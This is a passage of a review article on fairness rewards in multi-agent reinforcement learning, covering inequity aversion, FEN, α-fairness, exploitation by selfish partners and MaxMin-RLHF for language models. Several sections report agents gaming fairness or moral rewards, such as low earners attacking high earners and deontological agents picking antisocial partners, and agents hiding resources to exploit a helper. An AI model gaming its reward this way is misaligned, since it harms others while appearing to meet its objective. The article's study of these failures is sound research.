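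Their strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. Without the smoothing, an agent with fewer apples than each of its four neighbours would gain 1 + 5 = 6 in adjusted reward from one more apple. It would gain 5/4 = 1.25 if one neighbour lost an apple instead, which is more than the 1 that an ordinary agent earns by picking an apple.

Which kind of aversion helped depended on the game:

| Game | Guilt | Envy |
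|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, but much of the group had to feel guilt | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five agents felt guilt | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its penalty by removing waste, because this makes apples grow for them. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently did a lot of cleaning. Hughes and colleagues call guilty agents "quite exploitable", since agents without guilt can benefit from their cleaning. Envy didn't help because fining a neighbour removes no waste.

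In Harvest, an envious agent fined neighbours that took too many apples, and they learned to hold back. However, the group's return after fines rose much less than the number of apples it ate, because the fines offset much of the gain. When the researchers delayed the envy signal in Harvest or the guilt signal in Cleanup, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that agents learn more easily from an immediate penalty than from a shortage of apples hundreds of steps later.

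Hughes and colleagues focus on the group's total return, its sustainability and its equality, so their main results don't show how the poorest agent fared. An envious agent in Harvest also has no reason to help anyone poorer than itself. It benefits the group only because the neighbours earning more than it are usually the ones overharvesting. If the high earners did no harm, envy would still give it a reason to punish them.

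### A fair distribution that left the poorest better off

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared several fairness rewards and reported the poorest agent's return. In one task, ten agents of different sizes and speeds chase three ghosts. An agent that catches a ghost earns a reward of 1 and becomes larger and faster, up to a limit, and a new ghost appears elsewhere. Early success makes later success more likely, a pattern known as the Matthew effect.

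Their own method, FEN, rewards an agent with

(ū/c) / (ε + |u_i/ū − 1|),

where u_i is the agent's average reward per step so far, ū is the average of these across the group, c is a constant and ε is 0.1. The reward is higher when the group earns more and when the agent is closer to the group's average. Each agent also has a controller that switches between four sub-policies. One pursues the agent's own earnings, and the others learn distinct ways of behaving that the controller can use to make the outcome fairer.

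The table gives the number of ghosts caught, averaged over five training runs. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, measures inequality.

| Reward | Total | Poorest | Richest | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 84 | 1 | 22 | 0.93 |
| Own ghosts only | 791 | 1 | 202 | 0.86 |
| Inequity aversion | 702 | 2 | 152 | 0.80 |
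| Group average | 527 | 2 | 126 | 0.86 |
| Group minimum | 18 | 0 | 7 | 2.04 |
| FEN | 830 | 79 | 94 | 0.06 |
| FEN's reward without sub-policies | 251 | 23 | 26 | 0.06 |

FEN raised the poorest agent's catch from 1 to 79 without reducing the total. The agents' fairness sub-policies kept them away from the ghosts, leaving them for others to catch. Catching ghosts is the task itself, so the poorest agent's catch is harder to inflate than a score that includes uneaten berries, though it isn't strictly a held-out measure because the reward depends on the same catches.

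The last two rows have the same coefficient of variation, yet the poorest agent caught more than three times as many ghosts in one as in the other.

Agents trained on the group minimum caught fewer ghosts than agents that moved at random. Jiang and Lu explain that the minimum was always close to zero, so the agents had almost nothing to learn from.

The group minimum did better in their other two tasks, but only slightly better than self-interest. In one, four agents share a resource that only one can use at a time, so each would get 25% of the time if they kept it in constant use and shared it equally. The agent with the least access got 0% under self-interest, 4% under inequity aversion, 7% under the group minimum and 18% under FEN. A single central policy trained on the minimum did even worse. The resource was in use only 12% of the time, and the agent with the least access got nothing.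 Central control had helped the foragers in Schossau and colleagues' study, so its benefit evidently depends on the task and the learning method.

In the third task, five agents each make a different part, and the number of products the factory can finish is limited by the agent that has made the fewest parts. Self-interested agents finished 19 products, agents trained on the minimum 20, and FEN agents 48. Much of FEN's advantage came from its sub-policies, without which its agents finished only 15 products.

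### When agents cannot earn the same amount

Inequity aversion treats a difference in earnings as a sign that an agent has behaved badly. That may be reasonable if all agents have the same opportunities. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when agents' opportunities differ.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner always serves five extra years because of an earlier conviction. The table gives both sentences in years, with the first prisoner's sentence first:

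| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| First defects | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

If both prisoners cooperate, their sentences differ by five years. If the second prisoner defects instead, it serves one year less and the first serves two years more, so the gap shrinks to two years. A purely selfish prisoner gains 1 from this switch. One with an envy weight of α goes from −6 − 5α to −5 − 2α, a gain of 1 + 3α. With α = 1, the second prisoner gains 4 instead of 1, and most of the extra gain comes from harming the other prisoner. The second prisoner gains the same amount from defecting if the first prisoner defects.

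Demir and colleagues built the same problem into a game of Harvest with ten agents. Five agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. Agents could use a beam to remove one another from the game for 25 steps. The study compared two existing fairness rewards, inequity aversion and social value orientation. Social value orientation penalises an agent according to how far the ratio between the others' average smoothed reward and its own is from a target, here equality.

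Social value orientation gave low earners a reason to attack high earners. An agent removed for 25 steps earns nothing during that time, and its smoothed reward decays to about 6% of its previous value (0.891²⁵). Removing a high earner therefore lowers the average that a low earner compares itself with, which reduces the low earner's penalty even if it gains no apples.

The agents behaved as this incentive would suggest. Low and high earners hit other agents about equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners targeted them. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of agents improving a fairness measure by harming others, but the high earners may have been hit more often because of where they stood. A count of which type hit which would help to tell these explanations apart.

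Inequity aversion failed in a different way. The low earners stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty on low earners for falling behind. With their weight of α = 3, if all ten agents pick an apple at once, a low earner's penalty is 3/9 × 5 × (1.5 − 0.5) ≈ 1.67, over three times the 0.5 it earned.

But its reward would be even lower if it stood still. If the low earner alone picks nothing, its penalty is 3/9 × (5 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 3.17, and it also loses the 0.5 for the apple. Picking apples therefore still gives a higher reward, and the low earners seem to have failed to learn this, possibly because their penalties depended mainly on what other agents did, which would have obscured the effect of their own actions. The result was bad for the worst-off, but the agents didn't game the reward, because standing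 still didn't raise it.

### Three repairs

Demir and colleagues changed both fairness rewards in three ways. One was to compare each agent's success with its own range instead of comparing raw earnings. If e is an agent's current smoothed reward, its adjusted value is

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min),

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values so far. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation then gives both prisoners a score of 0.67, so there is no gap. If the second prisoner defects against a cooperator, it scores 1 and its victim scores 0. Envy no longer rewards the defection, and guilt now counts against it. If the second prisoner still cares about its actual sentence, it gets −6 from cooperating and −5 − β from defecting, so cooperating is better when β is above 1.

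The researchers also gave stronger social penalties to agents with more influence over the game. In Harvest, the weight on inequity aversion was 6 for high earners and 4 for low earners. The researchers had to choose these weights in advance, although they suggest that agents could learn them.

The last change limited each agent to local information. An agent sees the adjusted values of the agents in its view, and those agents pass on their latest estimates for the agents it can't see. Earlier methods required every agent to have access to all the others' rewards at every step.

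In Harvest, low earners with the repaired inequity aversion participated actively again. With the repaired social value orientation, the difference in time spent out of the game disappeared, and the agents harvested more sustainably.

The repairs also helped in Coins, a game where two agents collect coins of two colours. In the ordinary version, an agent gains 1 for any coin it collects, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its colour. Agents that pick up coins indiscriminately therefore lose on average as much as they gain. In the version with unequal rewards, selfish learners did this, and their average return fell to about zero. Agents with the repaired inequity aversion learned to collect only coins of their own colour.

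Each result comes from ten training runs. Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also report results by type of agent rather than for the worst-off individual.

Comparing agents with their own ranges removes the incentive to attack high earners, but the reward no longer reflects that low earners are poor, which is a problem for anyone who cares about the worst-off. A low earner at the top of its range counts as doing as well as a high earner at the top of its own, although it receives a third as much per apple.

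The adjustment also creates a loophole, because an agent that once had a lucky streak can look deprived. If two agents each have a smoothed reward of 4, but one's has ranged from 0 to 10 and the other's from 0 to 4, their adjusted values are 0.4 and 1. Demir and colleagues found that the ranges settled quickly during training, and they report no agent that exploited the loophole.

### Levelling down

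Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise algorithms that become fairer by levelling down. The incentive to do this depends on the reward. Suppose two agents have 2 and 8 apples, and the richer one loses four, or six, that nobody else receives:

| Measure | (2,8) | (2,4) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer agent's reward with α = 5 | −28 | −8 | 2 |
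| Richer agent's reward with β = 0.05 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 2 |
| FEN's reward, leaving out c | 7.1 | 6.9 | 20 |
| Gini index | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Inequity aversion gives the poorer agent a reward of 20 when the richer agent loses four apples. The minimum stays at 2, so a maximin reward neither encourages nor discourages the loss.

A maximin reward could still encourage attacks on the rich. In Harvest, knocking a rich agent out of the game leaves apples for others. If the poorest agent collects them, the minimum rises and the attack earns a reward. Unlike levelling down, this helps the worst-off agent, but designers may object to the attacks.

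FEN's reward is less predictable. It falls slightly when the richer agent's share drops from 8 apples to 4, but almost triples when it drops from 8 to 2. Sharing the original ten apples equally would earn 50, so sharing still earns much more than wasting apples. Jiang and Lu prove that the best policies under their reward use all the resources and divide them equally. The proof doesn't rule out an imperfect learner settling on an equal but wasteful outcome. The FEN agents without sub-policies were equal but caught only 251 ghosts between them, although the poorest of them did much better than it would have among selfish agents.

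Agents rewarded for levelling down may also help the worst-off. In Woodgate and Ajmeri's berry world, for example, the egalitarian agents raised the poorest agent's total and lowered the richest agent's.

### From the sum to the minimum

Some rewards favour the worst-off without ever paying for levelling down. One family of them, α-fairness, comes from research on how to divide capacity in communication networks. For positive returns r₁ to r_n, the score is

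Σ r_i^(1−α) / (1−α),

or the sum of the logarithms of the returns if α = 1. This α is unrelated to the envy weight. At α = 0 the score is the ordinary sum, and at α = 1 it ranks outcomes in the same order as the Nash product. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the minimum.

A small gain for an agent with return r raises the α-fairness score by r^(−α) times that gain. A gain for an agent with return 3 therefore counts 3^α times as much as the same gain for an agent with return 9, which means equally at α = 0, three times as much at α = 1 and 243 times as much at α = 5. Every agent's weight is above zero, so making anyone worse off without helping others lowers the score. α-fairness scores (3,9,9) above (4,4,4) until α reaches about 4.7, after which it ranks (4,4,4) higher, as the minimum does.

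Experiments have used values far below that. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in Cleanup and Harvest with α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Higher values generally made the distribution more equal, but training became unstable above 1. At 1.5, one of their two algorithms had sharp drops in the number of apples collected in Cleanup.

Xu and colleagues explain that the worst-performing agents dominate the objective when α is high. If those agents explore badly or get stuck, the whole group receives an erratic learning signal. A reward based only on the minimum would be the extreme case of this problem, which fits the failure of Jiang and Lu's agents trained on the minimum. Xu and colleagues compare total apples and the Gini index, so the effect on the poorest agent's return remains unclear.

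An earlier paper by the same group gives a better idea of what the poorest agents gained at α = 1. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents in Cleanup either on the sum of everyone's returns or on the sum of their logarithms. With the plain sum, the group ate about 40 apples per episode and its Gini index was near 0.8. Only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or stayed idle, and the poorest ate almost nothing. With logarithms, the group ate about 120 apples and all seven agents ate similar amounts, so even the poorest would have eaten roughly 17.

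The paper's explanation is that an agent trained on the sum earns reward from others' harvests whatever it does, so it may settle into a role that contributes little. With logarithms, an apple adds more to the score when it is eaten by an agent that has eaten few, which gives the group a reason to keep exploring when some agents fall behind. The researchers add that apples grew too quickly for seven agents to create much scarcity, so a harder version might produce a sharper conflict between fairness and the total harvest.

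When each agent gave the logarithm of its own return a weight of 1 and the logarithms of the others' returns a weight of 0.7, the group ate more apples than under complete altruism, where all the weights were 1. When the weight on others was 0.2, the harvest fell because agents had less incentive to clean. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also combines concern for others with a preference for fairness in social dilemmas. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) studies a simpler game in which one agent makes an offer and another responds. When fairness had a weight of 0.5, the proposer stopped making low offers and made only fair ones.

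### Balancing an agent's return against the average

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, kept the rewards the same but changed how agents learn from them. Their method, FCGrad, calculates two policy gradients for each agent, one for its own return and one for the group's average return. If the two gradients conflict, FCGrad gives priority to the one for the lower return, but removes the part of it that would reduce the other return.

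Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the agent's own gradient is (1, 0) while the group's is (−1, 1). The gradients conflict because their dot product, −1, is negative. If the agent earns less than the average, FCGrad updates the policy in the direction (0.5, 0.5). A small step that way raises the agent's own return and leaves the average unchanged.

Kim and Sycara prove that neither return falls under these updates if the steps are small enough. Under further assumptions, including that conflicts keep recurring, they also prove that every agent's return converges to the average. But if one agent gains while the average stays the same, the others must lose the same amount in total. The first proof therefore can't guarantee that no agent loses when all of them learn at once. The poorest agent may even bear the loss. In a group with returns of 1, 4 and 10, the average is 5, so FCGrad prioritizes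 the individual return of the agent with 4, even if its gain comes from the agent with 1.

Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad in Cleanup, Harvest and an unfair version of Coins, with four training runs for each. In each game, FCGrad gave the worst-off agent the highest return of all the methods they compared. When the four agents in Cleanup were trained to maximize their average return, one did most of the cleaning while another took most of the apples. FCGrad gave all four reasonably similar returns, with about the same average.

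In the unfair version of Coins, equalising the agents' returns can raise the minimum but lower the total. Fifteen in every sixteen coins are green, and an agent still loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. If both agents collect only their own coins, the green agent earns 15/16 per coin that appears and the red agent 1/16. The green agent can equalise their returns by letting the red agent take green coins amounting to 7/32 of all coins. Both then earn 9/32. The minimum is 4.5 times as high, but the total falls by 44% because of the penalties. If the green agent instead left most of its coins uncollected, both could earn 1/16, and the Gini index would be just as low.

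The Harvest results include a milder case of the same problem. Inequity aversion had the lowest Gini index, 0.087 compared with 0.093 for FCGrad, which made it the fairest method by that measure alone. But its agents earned little, and the poorest agent did better under FCGrad.

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, required a team's policy to treat its members interchangeably, so that two agents that swap places also swap behaviour. This prevents the team from permanently assigning the worst role to the same member. They found that the size of the trade-off between fairness and team performance depends on the agents' skill. A skilled team can probably rotate its roles and still perform well, while a weaker one may succeed only if each agent keeps the role it does best.

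## Experiments and models with selfish partners

Partners may take advantage of an agent that protects the worst-off. Hughes and colleagues saw this in Cleanup, where agents without guilt benefited when agents with guilt cleaned. In most experiments on fairness rewards, however, every agent has the same type of reward. Schossau and colleagues leave open how a group of maximin and selfish agents would behave.

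### When it pays to look poor

Suppose a helper gathers ten berries a day and its partner can gather up to six. The helper's reward is the smaller of their two berry counts, so whenever the partner has fewer, the helper gives it berries until they have the same number. The partner's reward counts only its own berries, minus 0.6 for the effort of gathering each one.

If the partner gathers six berries, the helper gives it two and both hold eight. Subtracting 3.6 for the partner's effort leaves it with a payoff of 4.4. If the partner idles, the helper gives it five berries and nothing is subtracted, so its payoff is 5. The partner does better by idling, although the two agents then have ten berries between them instead of sixteen.

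In general, a partner that gathers x berries, each taking effort worth c berries, ends up with (10 + x)/2 − cx. Each extra berry adds only 1/2 − c, because the helper then gives half a berry less, so the partner does better by idling when c is above 1/2. Without a helper, it would gather berries as long as c was below 1, so the help makes it idle when c is between 1/2 and 1. In a group of four that levels all holdings, an agent keeps a quarter of what it gathers and does better by idling when c is above 1/4. A partner that can gather more than the helper has less reason to idle, since it keeps everything it gathers once it is the richer of the two. If it could gather twenty berries, it would do better by idling only when c was above 0.75.

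The table gives the smaller holding, which is the helper's reward, and what the partner has left after its effort:

| | Partner gathers six | Partner idles |
|---|---|---|
| Helper shares | Minimum 8, partner 4.4 | Minimum 5, partner 5 |
| Helper never shares | Minimum 6, partner 2.4 | Minimum 0, partner 0 |

The helper gets a higher reward by sharing, whatever the partner does. A helper that treats its partner's behaviour as fixed will therefore learn to share, and the partner will learn to idle. The minimum is then 5. If the helper never shared, the partner would work and the minimum would be 6. The economist James Buchanan described this problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975). If a giver always prefers helping to not helping, its threats to stop are not credible, and the recipient has no need to work. Buchanan argued that the giver must be willing to withhold help even when this hurts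 both sides in the short run.

A partner can do even better by hiding what it holds. If it gathers six berries and hides them all, the helper sees an agent with nothing and gives it five. The partner then has eleven berries, or 7.4 after subtracting its effort, and the helper has five. Hiding benefits the partner however small the effort, because the helper gives it an extra half berry for each berry it hides.

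If the partner also hides the gift and asks again, the helper gives it 2.5 berries and then 1.25, and is left with 1.25. Each gift raises the recorded minimum from zero, but the true minimum falls from 6 to 1.25. The helper is now the worst-off agent, although its reward for each gift was positive.

### Moral learners against selfish ones

The experiments closest to this case use simple games in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired a selfish Q-learner with learners that each had one of five moral rewards. Each pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs.

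In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The selfish learner came to defect against everyone, with these results at the end of training:

| Type | Reward in each round | Result against the selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Both players' total payoff | Cooperates while the other defects |
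| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other cooperated last time | Cooperates while the other defects |
| Kindness | +5 for cooperating | Cooperates while the other defects |
| Equality | 1 minus the payoff gap divided by the total | Both defect |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness | Cooperates while the other defects |

The selfish learner exploited four of the five types in every run. The deontological reward penalizes an agent for betraying a cooperator but gives it no reason to retaliate against a defector. Equal weights on kindness and equality didn't protect the mixed agent either. It became defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

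The equality agent's refusal to cooperate raised the worst-off player's payoff from 1 to 2 per round. The equality agent also exploited the other moral types in 15–20% of runs, but Tennant and colleagues found that this was because it had not finished learning. Its reward does favour defending itself against the selfish learner, since against a constant defector it earns 1 for defecting and 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 for cooperating.

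Selfish learners cooperated more in the other two games. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, they exploited the four cooperative types in a little over half of the runs. In the stag hunt, they cooperated with these types in over 55% of runs and exploited them in at most 43%. A defector in the stag hunt gets 4 against a cooperator but would get 5 by cooperating, so this exploitation probably reflects poor learning rather than greed.

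Tennant and colleagues measured the lower of the two payoffs, but they confirm that no agent was trained to maximise it. The payoffs still show how an agent with that reward should respond in a single round:

| Game | Minimum if both cooperate | If one defects | If both defect | Best maximin reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 2 | Defect |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
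| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 2 | Defect |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a maximin agent would be harder to exploit than a utilitarian or kind one, because cooperating with a defector makes the maximin agent itself the worst-off. It also has a clearer reason to cooperate than the equality agent, which earns the same reward whether both cooperate or both defect. But in the volunteer's dilemma, the maximin agent's best reply to a defector is to cooperate, and a selfish partner that learns this gets 5 every round while the maximin agent gets 2. A maximin agent keeps helping a partner that gives nothing back whenever refusing would leave someone even worse off. The idle forager benefits from this too, because it would have no berries without the helper.

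### Populations in which agents choose their partners

Agents may be able to avoid exploitation by choosing whom to deal with. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested this in populations of sixteen agents. There were nine types: selfish agents, the four unmixed moral types, and an antisocial opposite of each of those four, such as an agent rewarded for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight.

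In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' latest moves, picked a partner and played a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player received a reward of 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 4 and its partner received 0. The results are averages over 20 runs.

About 70% of players cooperated by the end when the majority was utilitarian or kind. The lower payoff in a pair averaged around 1.5 in these populations and was also relatively high with an equality majority. In the other populations, it was between 0.5 and 1.

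Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, but they cooperated almost 40% of the time when most agents in the population valued equality. With a utilitarian majority, their cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training. Tennant and colleagues attribute the difference to the equality agents also cooperating only about 40% of the time, so that selfish agents could not rely on exploiting them. However, pairs in the population with an equality majority were as likely to reach equal payoffs by both defecting as by both cooperating.

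Deontological agents lose moral reward only for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, so their safest partner is one that always defects. When they were in the majority, they unexpectedly chose antisocial partners and cooperated with them almost every time. They collected a lot of moral reward but the lowest game payoffs of any agent type. This resembles gaming of the moral reward, although the deontological agents were the ones harmed.

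No type in this study had a maximin reward either. If an agent's reward were the lower payoff in its own pair, it could earn 3 by choosing a cooperator but at most 1 by choosing a constant defector, so it should look for cooperators. That would protect it from selfish partners but also lead it to avoid a partner too poor to give anything.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) shows that selfish learners can also move away from universal defection without any moral partners, simply because they learn at different speeds. Researchers who add maximin agents to a selfish population should therefore give both types the same learning rates. Otherwise they can't tell whether the reward or the difference in learning rates caused any change.

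### A learning rule that draws selfish partners into cooperation

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found a fair learner that selfish partners rarely exploit. A player's strategy in their model consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A selfish learner tries small random changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. The fair learner uses one of two criteria to decide whether to keep a change, either that it raises the players' total payoff or that it narrows the gap between their payoffs. The larger the gap, the more often it uses the second criterion.

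In one game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. When two selfish learners played, both ended up cooperating in about 6% of 100,000 runs. When one of them used the fair rule, most runs ended in mutual cooperation.

This worked even when both players began by always defecting. Their payoffs are then equal, so the fair learner tries to raise the total and starts to cooperate occasionally. As the gap between their payoffs grows, it makes its cooperation depend on what the other player does. Once cooperation earns the selfish player more than defection, that player adapts too.

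The rule needs to include both the total payoff and the gap between the two players' payoffs. A learner that considered only the total kept cooperating while its selfish partner defected, and one that considered only the gap got the same low payoff as its partner.

These results are closely related to maximin, because for two payoffs a and b

min(a, b) = ½ × [(a + b) − |a − b|].

With two players, raising the minimum payoff is the same as raising the total minus the gap between the payoffs. But a maximin learner judges every change by the total and the gap together, which can keep it from starting to cooperate. Suppose both players always defect and get 0. If the learner cooperates a tenth of the time, its payoff falls to −0.1 and its partner's rises to 0.2. The fair learner may keep this change because the total has risen, but a maximin learner would reject it because the minimum has fallen,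 and both players would go on defecting. A maximin learner might do better from other starting points, but McAvoy and colleagues did not test one.

The fair rule also needs time to succeed. When McAvoy and colleagues let the more successful rule spread through a population, selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies. With more than about 60 chances, the fair rule took over even if few players had started with it. A selfish partner that expects to leave soon can therefore gain by exploiting a fair one.

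Human partners may be less selfish than these learners. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against a computer, and compared a generous program with an extortionate one that took a larger share of the gains. People would have earned the most money against either program by cooperating in every round. Their cooperation with the generous program rose from 31% in the first three rounds to 85% in the last three, but with the extortionate program it stayed at about a third.

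### Work that continues after the pay stops

Agents that respond to rewards from others can be exploited too. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) studied a game in which one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 unit of reward, before another can collect 1.1 at a door. Agents that learned independently both stayed where they were and earned 0. Chelărescu then used agents that could give each other rewards and that learned how those rewards would change the other's behaviour.

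One agent learned to pull the lever in return for payment. The other agent then stopped paying, but the first kept pulling the lever and earned less than 0. Chelărescu measures exploitation as how much less an agent earns, including payments, than it would have earned as an independent learner.

When Chelărescu allowed agents to reject payments, exploitation and cooperation both disappeared, and both agents went back to earning 0. A fair deal is hard to find in this game because the worker needs at least 1 to cover its cost and the other agent loses out if it pays more than 1.1. Agents might find one more easily in a game with larger gains to divide.

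In Cleanup, one agent picked apples and paid the other to clean. The payer ended up with about −60, while the cleaner earned about 100. Independent learners earned about 5 each. Whenever the payer tried to reduce its payments enough to make a profit, the cleaner stopped working.

Refusing to work unpaid protects an agent only if refusing leaves it better off than working. In the lever game, a worker that stays put loses nothing. If it instead lost 2 by staying put, because it would go hungry, it would do better to pull the lever for nothing and lose 1. By Chelărescu's measure, nobody would be exploiting this worker, since it would have done worse alone. The measure therefore misses exploitation of the agents with the worst alternatives.

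### What protection costs the worst-off

A helper could give berries only to partners that work. The able partner would then gather six, since 4.4 is better than nothing, and the minimum would rise from 5 to 8. But a partner too badly injured to forage would get nothing. If a share q of partners are injured and the helper can't tell which, the average minimum is 8(1 − q) with conditional help and 5 with unconditional help. Conditional help therefore gives a higher average when fewer than three in eight partners are injured. A designer who prioritizes the worst-off partner would still object, because an injured partner would get no berries instead of five.

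Reducing help to idle partners does less harm than refusing it. If idle partners receive four berries instead of five, an able partner is better off working (4.4 compared with 4), and an injured partner loses only one berry. The cut has to be larger when the work is harder. If effort subtracts 0.9 per berry, an able partner has only 8 − 5.4 = 2.6 left after working, so an idle one must receive less than that.

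The helper could instead include effort in its measure of well-being. If the able partner gathers six berries, the group has 16 − 3.6 = 12.4 left after subtracting effort, and an equal division gives each agent 6.2. The partner prefers this to the 5 it gets by idling, and an injured partner still receives five berries. But the helper must know how much effort the work takes. If the partner could convince the helper that each berry took 0.9 in effort instead of 0.6, it would end up with 7.1.

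Checking what partners hold would discourage hiding, but it could make them idle instead. Suppose the helper gives nothing to a partner it catches. Hiding six berries then earns the partner 7.4 if the helper doesn't check and 2.4 if it does. If the helper checks on more than 48% of days, hiding earns less on average than the 5 berries from idling. Honest work earns 4.4, so the partner idles. The minimum stays at 5 and nobody gathers the other six berries. To make honest work the best option, the helper would also have to give idle partners less. If it gave them four berries, it would need to check on more than half of all days.

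Checks can also harm those in real need. If a check wrongly finds hidden berries 5% of the time, an injured partner checked every other day goes without help on 2.5% of days. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, describe a similar trade-off when organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Weak enforcement leaves harmful gaming profitable, but excessive enforcement discourages useful cooperation. The same difficulty would arise in training a language model to help its least satisfied users if users could exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

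Reciprocity relies on past behaviour, which may be easier to observe than need. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built agents that start by cooperating, respond to defection and then try to return to cooperation. The simplest strategy of this kind copies the partner's last move. With the payoffs of the 2023 prisoner's dilemma and a discount factor of 0.9, a selfish partner playing against this strategy earns 3/0.1 = 30 by always cooperating and 4 + 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 22 by always defecting.

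In larger groups, agents can rely on reputations. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a majority of 45 Q-learners and a minority of five. A donor could give up 1 to give another agent 10, and a social norm determined whether its choice earned it a good or a bad reputation. Under a norm called stern judging, donors earn a good reputation by helping agents with good reputations or refusing those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. This norm produced high cooperation and similar average payoffs for the two groups. When the population used stern judging within groups but judged dealings between groups only by whether the donor gave, often only the majority benefited.

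*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* reports that a defecting majority leads the minority to defect, but not the other way round. It also finds that reinforcement learners cooperate fairly under fewer norms than an equilibrium analysis would suggest.

Every donor in Smit and Santos's model is able to help. If some agents had nothing to give, stern judging would give them a bad reputation for failing to help others in good standing, and agents who then refused to help them would keep a good reputation. A designer could exempt agents with no berries from the norm, but selfish agents would then have another reason to hide their berries.

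## Language models trained for the least satisfied group of users

Developers train language models on the judgements of people who often disagree about what makes a good answer. A maximin reward trains the model to improve its answers for the group that likes them least. Here the worst-off are users, and the model has no resources of its own to protect, so the designer doesn't have to overcome selfishness. But satisfaction can't be counted directly, as berries can in a simulation, so the program has to estimate it from people's choices. Those estimates can be wrong, and people can answer dishonestly.

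### From choices to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, which gives them a reference model. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a second network, the reward model, to their choices. Most versions assume that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])),

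where r is the reward model's score. A difference of 1 therefore corresponds to choosing the better answer 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced a maximin version. It has a separate reward model r_u for each group u and maximises

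min over u of (average of r_u over prompts and answers) − β × (distance from the reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is a minimum of expected rewards, so a model can score well by pleasing each group only half the time.

### Why one reward model fails a minority

Suppose 80% of people pick a detailed answer over a brief one nine times out of ten, and the other 20% pick the brief one just as often. In the pooled data, the detailed answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. A single reward model scores the detailed answer about 1.05 higher than the brief one, although it should be 2.2 higher for the majority and 2.2 lower for the minority. A language model trained on that score learns to give everyone detailed answers.

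Chakraborty and colleagues prove that more data can't remove this error. Their lower bound on the gap between the pooled reward model and a group's own is proportional to how distinctive the group's preferences are and to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the feedback. What they call an impossibility result rules out a single reward model that fits every group, but it doesn't rule out a language model that serves every group tolerably well.

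Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example where pooling two groups' preferences hides a compromise. Half the population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons are all ties, so a single reward model may favour A or C, which leaves half the people with nothing. With a separate reward model for each group, a designer who maximises the minimum or the Nash product can pick B. Maximising the utilitarian sum gives no reason to prefer B, because the sum is 1 for every option.

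Zhong and colleagues analyse all three welfare measures and bound how far the learned policy can fall short when data are limited. Their pessimistic method judges each policy by the lowest welfare consistent with the data. They assume that the system knows which party each person belongs to and that people answer honestly.

### The algorithm and its first results

MaxMin-RLHF doesn't need to know the groups in advance, only how many there are:

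1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each person to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices.
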